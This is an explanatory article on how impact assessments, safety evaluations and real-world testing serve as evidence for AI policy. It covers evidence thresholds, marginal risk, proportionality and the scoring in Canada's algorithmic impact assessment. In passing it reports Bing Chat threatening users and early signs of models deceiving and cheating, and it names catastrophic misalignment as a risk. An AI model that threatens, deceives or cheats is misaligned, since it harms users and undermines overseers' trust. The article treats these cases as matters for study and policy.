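# AI impact assessments, safety evaluations and real-world testing as evidence for policy

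## What the three kinds of evidence are

Governments that write rules for AI rely on three main kinds of evidence about how a system affects people. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account, usually written before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities or tendencies relevant to harm. Real-world testing is a limited trial of a system on real users, real cases or live infrastructure, before or during general use. The systems range from programs that select welfare claims for fraud checks to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

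Different professions developed these methods. Their vocabularies overlap badly, and the same word often covers quite different work.

### Impact assessments and audits

Impact assessment is the oldest of these practices. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a planned action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to publish a statement, so that residents and outside experts can object before building starts. Lawmakers later applied the method to privacy and data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that finds its use of personal data is high-risk must consult the data protection authority.

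*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to software that public agencies use to make or guide decisions. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that had urged the idea on New York City's planned task force on automated decisions in an earlier post with the same title. Under the proposal, before acquiring a system, an agency would describe it publicly, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and plan how outside researchers could examine it. The agency could then still negotiate or reject the system. The public would comment, and people could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues thought data protection assessments fell short because organisations did not have to publish them and the process had no built-in outside review. They also wanted the duty to cover systems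 that never pass through procurement. The data-analysis firm Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

The organisation that builds or commissions a system usually writes its impact assessment, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020). Most of the systems assessed make or shape decisions about individuals, in areas such as welfare, hiring and immigration. Canada's government has its agencies fill in a scored questionnaire. But Facebook and Google have commissioned human rights assessments of their own products, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021). Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which opened in 2023, works with the people a system would affect. In one pilot, community members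 tried to provoke bad answers from a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence.

An audit differs from an impact assessment, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, defines an audit as a formal check of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Insiders or an independent third party may carry it out. An auditor starts from a rule or hypothesis and looks for departures from it, while an impact assessor asks an open question about consequences.

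The best-known AI audits are narrow. In the Gender Shades study, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK use as their example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three companies' face-analysis services and compared the gender each service guessed with the true label. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. A repeat audit a year later found that the rate for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points across those services, so the first audit plausibly did some good. But an audit like this covers only what its designers chose to measure, so a system found to treat men and women alike may still discriminate by age.

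The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that the word "audit" is also ambiguous in statutes, where it may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Anyone relying on an audit therefore needs to know who did it and what they could see.

### Safety evaluations, capabilities and propensities

Safety evaluations come out of computer science and security testing. Developers of general-purpose models run most of them, usually before release, and governments now run some too. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed both in 2025. Eleven jurisdictions now have such a body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

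"Evaluation" is a loose word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as an umbrella term and criticizes its widespread use to mean only benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, human or automated testers vary their attacks until the system does something harmful or forbidden, or until they run out of time. Neither method can show how much a model changes what people achieve. To measure that, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model.

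Safety evaluations also measure two different properties. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. One model might be able to write an excellent phishing email but refuse almost every request for one. Another might lie often but badly. The first has a dangerous capability and a reassuring propensity. A test designed for one property can easily miss the other.

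The mathematics differs as well. For capabilities, researchers can borrow a model from school examinations, called item response theory, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability θ and the difficulty b of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%; when ability is two units higher, it is about 88%. More ability always helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak, as when a medical chatbot is too cautious or too bold. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the model so that success is likely only while the trait lies between a lower and an upper limit, which depend on the task. This work is at an early stage. The field has mostly measured capabilities, and the first set of scoring guides for the new model covered only four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit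 of giving opinions without any knowledge of the subject.

The property to measure depends on the rule. A regulator worried about what a model could do for a determined criminal needs evidence on capability, while one worried about how it treats ordinary job applicants needs evidence on propensity.

### Real-world tests

Companies, public agencies and researchers test both decision software and general-purpose models in real use. A pilot is the highest-stakes form of this testing. It runs for a limited time, and the system's outputs affect actual cases.

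Real-world testing is a legal category in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The tester writes a plan that sets the population, duration and monitoring. A test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as putting the product on the market. Some tests take place inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm develops or tests a system within agreed limits and under a regulator's supervision. Outside the sandboxes, the Act at first provided for such tests only for high-risk uses on one of its lists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the option to high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation.

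Observation continues after release. The Act's term for this is post-market monitoring, in which a provider collects and reviews experience from use to spot anything that needs correcting.

### From hazard to harm

A hazard is something that could cause damage. Exposure is who encounters the hazard and how often. Harm is the damage that results. If a language model gives wrong doses for a medicine, the model is a hazard, the patients who ask it about doses are exposed, and those who take the wrong dose and fall ill are harmed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that writers on AI often confuse these terms with one another and with "risk". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

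The OECD makes a similar distinction in its terms for reporting failures, set out in *Name it to tame it*. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to injury, a breach of rights or other listed damage, and an AI incident is an event that has done so. Some accounts of how harm arises, such as *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), also include vulnerability, meaning circumstances such as poverty or little schooling that make exposed people easier to hurt.

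An impact assessment written before deployment covers the whole chain, but as a forecast based on earlier uses, test results and design records. Assessors also have to choose effects that they can describe and measure. Watkins and colleagues warn that these "impacts" are stand-ins for harms and may come to differ from what people actually suffer. For example, it is easier to estimate a building project's effect on a city's tax base than on a neighbourhood's sense of community. Somebody also still has to act to prevent the likely harms that an assessment identifies.

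Safety evaluations mostly measure the hazard. *AI Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that tests with fixed prompts cannot account for how people interpret and use a system's answers, and that red-teaming does not show whether the failures it finds occur in regular use. Field tests can show what people were exposed to, and whether, how often and for whom it was helpful or harmful. *CIRCLE* (2026) calls the difference between a model's scores and its results in deployment the "reality gap".

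A small pilot by NIST (2025) suggests that an application can score as more or less risky in realistic use than in laboratory tests. Testers tried several applications on mild tasks, such as planning meals or discussing a television series without spoilers, and NIST published example risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. One meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts but 2.80 when ordinary testers used it in realistic settings, while a television application's score rose from 2.29 to 4.29. Scoring methods could explain part of the difference, because only the field scores combine trained annotators' judgements with users' own impressions. But the annotators' scores alone move in the same directions, from 6.30 to 3.56 for the meal planner and from 2.29 to 3.58 for the television application. The fixed-prompt tests used only eight prompts about meals and three about television, so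 the results don't show how large such gaps usually are, but they are reason enough not to assume that laboratory tests overstate risk.

### One hiring tool, examined three ways

In an invented example, a retailer plans to buy a tool that scores CVs, and its recruiters will normally read only the high-scoring ones. The retailer expects 20,000 applications a year, 8,000 of them from women.

The impact assessment, which comes first, would cover who applies, which laws protect them, how a rejected applicant can get a human review, and whether the retailer needs the tool at all. It would probably list sex discrimination as a danger and include a commitment to check for it. But it would not measure how this particular tool treats women, and it would miss any problem that the people preparing it had not thought of.

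Next, a tester builds 2,000 comparable CVs and puts men's names on a random half and women's names on the rest. This is a propensity test; a capability test would check whether the tool can read a CV accurately. Suppose 400 of the men's CVs pass and 300 of the women's, so the women's pass rate is 75% of the men's. The four-fifths rule, a common yardstick in employment law, treats a selection process as suspect if any group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's, so the tool seems to fail.

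With samples of this size, however, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 66% to 85%, so the test does not settle whether the true ratio is below the 80% line. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* and found that three-quarters of results came with no estimate of variability, such as a confidence interval. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. The 80% line rests on legal precedent, and Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

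The laboratory test also leaves out the recruiters. Suppose the retailer runs a three-month pilot on warehouse jobs only, and 2,000 women apply. If the laboratory rates carry over, 600 of them pass where 800 would have passed at the men's rate, so the tool screens out 200 women whose applications would otherwise have been read. But recruiters also open many low-scoring applications, including 120 of those 200, which leaves 80 unread. If one in ten applications that a recruiter reads leads to a job offer, about eight women have lost an offer. If the retailer had instead used the tool for every vacancy all year, and recruiters had read no applications below the cutoff, the same hazard would have done ten times the harm, with 800 women's applications unread because of the bias and about 80 job offers lost.

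The pilot might also reveal unexpected problems. For example, some applicants might send a photograph of a paper CV, which the tool cannot read and scores at zero. Neither the assessment nor the laboratory test, which used clean text files, would have revealed this.

Even so, the pilot provides little evidence about the people harmed by wrong rejections. The retailer never meets the people it screens out, so it cannot tell how many would have been good hires unless recruiters also read a random sample of the low-scoring CVs. Three months of warehouse recruitment also reveal little about office jobs, or about people who decide not to apply when they hear that a machine reads the applications.

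## How much evidence to require before regulating

A regulator who waited for the retailer's pilot before writing rules on hiring tools would have learned more about the retailer's tool, but about eight women would have lost a job offer in the meantime. Before they consider test design, policymakers have to choose whether to respond only to harm that someone has measured or also to risks that nobody has yet observed.

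Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Early rules may be useless or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Researchers have robust evidence on AI-generated fake media and cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future abilities, they rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A government that required measured harm before regulating would therefore act on fake media but not on those future dangers, however severe they might be.

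The dispute became prominent in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements, including one by Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre. He called action on AI discrimination a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist", because nobody had produced massive evidence of it.

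### The case for a high bar

Researchers who call for evidence-based policy rarely accept only measured harm as evidence. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a "high evidentiary standard" when policy is "highly committal", which presumably means costly or hard to undo. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound, and counts theory and simulation among these methods. Public health has a grading system for studies and climate science has an international panel, but Bommasani argues that AI has no established way for scientists to agree on what the evidence shows.

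In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restrictions based on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful models to a few organisations might contain a dangerous one, but it also concentrates power and deprives defenders of useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a principle from political philosophy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable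 people can reject.

Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), cites US restrictions on encryption as a precedent. The government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies would not gain much time.

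The encryption case shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology, but one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention dynamite, after which Americans accepted lasting increases in police surveillance. They also concede that resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record on all three. If resilience isn't funded, requiring strong evidence before imposing restrictions leaves the public with less protection.

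### The case for acting before harm appears

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. Insults aimed at a demographic group are fairly easy to spot and to train a model to stop making, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Much of the field has also worked for, or taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

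A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time even if each flight had a 10% chance of failing.

Casper and colleagues print an extract from the Lofgren letter beside two older statements, without names, and invite readers to guess which is which. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the other, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking and later regretted it. Green called the demand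 for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case is good evidence about rhetoric but weaker evidence about AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the call for more proof was already unreasonable. No comparable body of studies exists for AI catastrophes, and people facing a false alarm would use the same words as Singer. But the tobacco case shows that a demand for more evidence can go on indefinitely if nobody has to say how much would be enough. It is fair to ask anyone who demands more evidence what result would change their mind.

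The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, uses the more recent example of COVID-19 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated from the growth of COVID-19 in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. The AI Futures Project thinks the doubters made the common mistake of being very unsure about a danger and then acting as if it certainly didn't exist. It admits that some scares come to nothing, like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that governments act on their best estimate.

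### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think much of the argument over how much evidence to require rests on treating all regulation alike. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers work, much like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule helps to reduce the uncertainty.

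They list 15 goals for process rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. Other goals cover security, computing power, shutdown procedures, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed fully required independent assessments.

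The best argument for requiring developers to document risks is that they otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, since an opponent in court may find the record and use it. If lawmakers refuse to require documentation until they see evidence of harm, that evidence may take a long time to appear.

The two camps largely agree on this point. Bommasani's 2024 article also calls for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose "evidence-seeking policies" of their own, and in 2026 they named transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers as common ground. The AI Futures Project also supports transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and describes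 Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Most of the remaining disagreement is about substantive rules, above all whether a government should ever block a model's release because of harm that has not happened.

Process rules have their own problems. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a system unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is plausible if registering means filling in a form, but less so if a rule requires months of testing. Requiring evidence also achieves little if nobody knows how to produce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a blueprint for US federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

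### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when waiting for a study is worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs 10, in any unit, and prevents a loss of 200 if a certain risk is real. The rule is worth adopting if the probability that the risk is real exceeds 10/200, or 5%. The regulator's best estimate is 10%, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 20. If the regulator can't learn more, it should adopt the rule.

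Now suppose that researchers can run a study first. If the risk is real, the study detects it 80% of the time; if not, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm. The probability of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. After an alarm, the probability that the risk is real rises to 0.08/0.26, about 31%, and the regulator adopts the rule. After an all-clear it falls to 0.02/0.74, about 2.7%, and the regulator does not. The expected cost is now the cost of the rule after an alarm plus the loss from risks that the study misses:

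0.26 × 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 2.6 + 4 = 6.6

The study saves 3.4 on average, which is also the most that anyone should pay for it.

So far, no harm occurs while the study is running. If a fraction f of the loss would fall during that time, the regulator can no longer prevent that part, and the expected cost becomes:

2.6 + 20f + 4(1 − f) = 6.6 + 16f

This reaches 10 when f is about 21%. If more than that share of the loss would occur before the results arrive, the regulator should adopt the rule at once. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a harm that builds up over decades than for one that could happen all at once next year.

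The regulator may also have a third option, a temporary rule. Suppose that the loss and the rule's cost are both spread evenly over time, and that a quarter of each would come during the study. A permanent rule still costs 10. Waiting without a rule costs 5 + 0.75 × 6.6, or about 9.95. Adopting the rule during the study, then keeping or repealing it depending on the result, costs 2.5 + 0.75 × 6.6, or about 7.45. The temporary rule has this advantage only if the government can repeal it, which is why entrenchment matters so much in the evidence dilemma. Researchers must also be able to do the study while the rule is in force. For example, they could not learn how people use a product if the rule kept it off the market.

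This study may not change the minds of people who start from very different estimates. For someone who thinks the risk is 1% likely to be real, an alarm raises the figure only to 3.9%, still too low to justify the rule. For someone who starts at 30%, an all-clear lowers it only to 9.7%, still high enough. If an improved study detected 90% of real risks with a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise the sceptic's estimate to 8.3%, and an all-clear would lower the worried person's to 4.5%. Either result would then give one of them a reason to change their mind about the rule. Improving a study can therefore resolve such a disagreement faster than running more studies of the same quality, which might never resolve it.

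Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the 10% or the 200, and they are right in the case of AI catastrophes. The answer also depends on details such as how much of the loss the rule prevents. If it prevented only half, it would need a probability above 10% to pay for itself, so a regulator who starts at 10% would have no clear reason to adopt it. But deciding to wait also requires assumptions about these quantities, and it is better to make them explicit.

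### Speculative or only untested

Critics of early regulation often call a risk "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor define a risk as speculative if we do not know whether it is really zero, and further observation or research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count nuclear war as speculative, because no observation is likely to reveal now whether one will happen. They do count catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results.

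The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, and no precise model exists for that risk either.

This objection counts against using the distinction to decide which risks should be given a probability. The definition is still useful, but it is not a reason to neglect a risk. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 even though its impact was speculative. Research is most worth funding when it could resolve the uncertainty about a risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend more of it.

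It seems fair to call a risk "speculative" when the argument for it depends on an assumption that nobody yet knows how to check, such as a claim about how a system far more capable than today's would behave. If a workable test exists and nobody has run it, the risk is only untested. Sex discrimination by the retailer's tool was an untested risk until someone sent matched CVs through it.

Some risks are no longer speculative even though the harm has not been observed. In 2025 several developers tested whether their new models could help novices make biological weapons. They could not rule it out, and they released the models with extra safeguards.

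The description can also go out of date. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". These included early signs of deception, cheating and models recognising their situation.

People who say there is no evidence of a risk should therefore also say how hard anyone has looked for it. In the worked example, an all-clear from the study lowers the estimate from 10% to 2.7%, but the estimate stays at 10% if nobody does the study.

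### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If a search engine readily provides the instructions for a poison, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. The investor Martin Casado argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Policy researchers outside the industry also use the idea. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls it generally sensible because it stops people from blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

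How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1% before modern AI, and a company's policy allows a new model to add at most 0.25 percentage points. If ten models in a row each add 0.2 points to the risk from those already available, all ten pass, and the chance of an attack triples to 3%. The second model would have failed if the company had compared it with the original 1%, because the risk would by then have risen by 0.4 points.

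The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep" but also points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. Williams and colleagues found that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

That may be a defensible choice for one company, which cannot control its rivals. It is a poor basis for law, because a regulator can set the same rule for every company and should therefore consider their combined risk. Even for a single company, the marginal share may not be small. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so on a simple count each one's share is between a third and a tenth of the total.

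The same issue arises with the hiring tool. If the retailer's recruiters had always passed women's CVs at 75% of the rate for men's, a tool that did the same would cause no marginal harm. The four-fifths rule would flag both the recruiters and the tool, because it compares women's pass rate with men's regardless of what the retailer did before.

### How much testing is proportionate

Lawmakers who want a risk tested must decide who has to test and how thoroughly. Laws on frontier models usually start with the amount of computation used in training. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the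 model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but Casper and colleagues defend using it for process rules, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. They would want more careful analysis before a government used it to restrict releases.

The law partly determines how thorough the tests must be. Under EU law, any measure must be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to the evaluations that the AI Act has required from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. A suitable evaluation provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate to a specific way in which harm could occur, and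 meet scientific standards of measurement. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one is at least as informative. The burden includes computing costs, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business. An evaluation is balanced if this burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

One case study concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing tests cover this danger. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even then probably could not manage a real attack, but a pass is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench more closely resembles how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses many more real flaws, so its results are statistically stronger, but it appears to cost the most. A regulator could require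 HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

This tiered approach suits models that are probably harmless, because most of them need only the first test. It saves less at the frontier, where models increasingly pass the easy tests and must then take the expensive ones. Mougan and colleagues would have evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate, and they give this considerable weight because EU law also contains a precautionary principle. But they have no established way to compare how informative two evaluations are, or to weigh information against burden. In the worked example, the study's value of up to 3.4 was calculated from assumed probabilities and losses. A regulator deciding whether to demand CyberGym has no such figure, and Mougan and colleagues accept that the decision will involve a value judgement.

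## How an algorithmic impact assessment is carried out

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, to decide how much scrutiny an automated decision needs. Departments must complete one before launching any system developed or bought since April 2020 that makes or supports decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rule covers simple if-then programs as well as machine learning. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments.

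The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. Points for the answers add up to a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. The Netherlands and the EU have methods that serve the same purpose without a score.

### The steps in order

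Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, while they can still change the plan, and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system they built. The Secretariat recommends a team from several disciplines. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, by Kaye, reports that IT staff often led the early assessments. An official in charge of the tool told Kaye that technical experts with no background in law or social effects may be poorly equipped for the work.

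The team begins by describing the decision and the system. It explains why the department wants to automate, whether it considered alternatives, and what would happen if the system never launched. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains more technical questions than earlier versions of the tool. The team names the system's developer, describes the model, and reports whether it keeps learning in use. It also reports whether it has checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode may for ethnicity.

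Next, officials identify the people affected and estimate what share of clients the system will cover, which groups could suffer most, and what could happen to someone whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. The 2025 text also covers people on whom the department will not use the system, which matters when software sorts applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools at Canada's immigration department that approve the eligibility of routine work-permit applicants and pass everyone else to an officer. The department rated the effect on rights as "little to no impact" because the tools cannot refuse anyone. It expected faster processing for all, since officers would have more time for complex cases. That may be right, but the questionnaire then in use had no question that would have revealed longer waits for complex cases.

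Officials then rate the severity of the effects on a four-step scale, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They do this separately for rights and freedoms, for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, for health, for economic interests and for the environment. They rate reversibility from reversible to irreversible, and duration from brief to perpetual, and explain their choices in writing. Until 2025 they rated what the impact on people would "likely be", but they now rate what it "may be". The two wordings could lead to quite different ratings for a system that usually works but occasionally harms someone seriously.

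The department must involve its lawyers from the concept stage and have its privacy officials review the assessment before publication. Consulting the public is closer to optional. Officials must state whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most and, if they did not, explain why, but they can proceed without having consulted them.

A department earns mitigation points for the safeguards it reports, such as testing data for bias, keeping a record of the system's decisions, letting staff override them and giving clients a way to appeal. It must also adopt whatever safeguards the directive prescribes for its impact level. Even after the department carries out the prescribed safeguards, only a new assessment with updated information can lower that level.

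Before launch, the department publishes the final assessment in English and French on the government's open data website. Publication can be useful to people outside government. For example, the immigration department released a supporting analysis for one of its tools that covered effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Immigration lawyers learned from it that country of origin and travel history affected how the tool sorted applicants. They had previously requested such documents with little success, according to Kaye.

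After launch, officials review the assessment on a schedule they set, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level.

### How the score works

The points are divided as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
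| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

A system is at Level I if its risk score is up to 25% of the maximum, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

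Suppose a project has a raw risk score of 90:

90 / 169 = 53%, which is Level III

With 62 mitigation points, the department applies the deduction:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 / 169 = 45%, which is Level II

The project would have stayed at Level III with 61 mitigation points. The 62nd point therefore takes 13.5 points off the risk score, and a 63rd would take off nothing more. The deduction changes a project's level only if its raw score is near a boundary. It lowers projects with raw scores of 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II, but a project with a raw score of 70 is at Level II with or without it. The deduction is also fairly hard to get. The immigration department's work-permit tools had 35 of the 46 mitigation points available at the time, two short of the threshold.

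The most important difference in duties between these levels is that a human must make the final decision in each case at Level III, while at Level II the system may decide without direct human involvement. Level III systems also need the approval of the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant. Both differences appear in the appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before the June 2025 amendments, and in the Secretariat's draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

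Level III also has stricter training and notice requirements. Under the older text, documentation was enough at Level II, but staff had to complete training courses at Level III. The draft would make technical training at Level III recurrent. The older text also required a department with a Level III system to publish a plain-language description of how the system's components work. An expert must review the system at either level, and anyone refused a benefit or service is entitled to an explanation. For the invented project, a single mitigation point could determine whether a person has to make the final decision.

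### Weights, self-assessment and unknown answers

Kaye found that Secretariat officials set the points by judging how important each question is relative to the others, so using personal data, for example, raises the score. The procedure does not include a check on whether systems with higher scores go on to do more harm.

Oddly, questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact, and severe impact alone can't put a system in the top half of the scale. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points for anything else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. A real system with effects that severe would also score points on other questions.

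A department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 mitigation points and qualify for the deduction. Departments also earn points for measures that the directive requires anyway, such as having a process to test for bias.

Dawn Hall, one of the officials responsible for the tool, told Kaye that the purpose of scoring is to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. This is reasonable, since even a crude score is probably better than letting each department choose its own duties.

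But departments still choose their own answers, and they are not required to work with the Secretariat's specialists. The specialists' director, Benoit Deshaies, told Kaye that assessments vary in quality and tend to be more robust when departments work with his team. To increase and verify compliance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister, one rank below the deputy head, approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. A senior official who has to sign has a reason to ask questions, although this official also runs the programme that would use the system.

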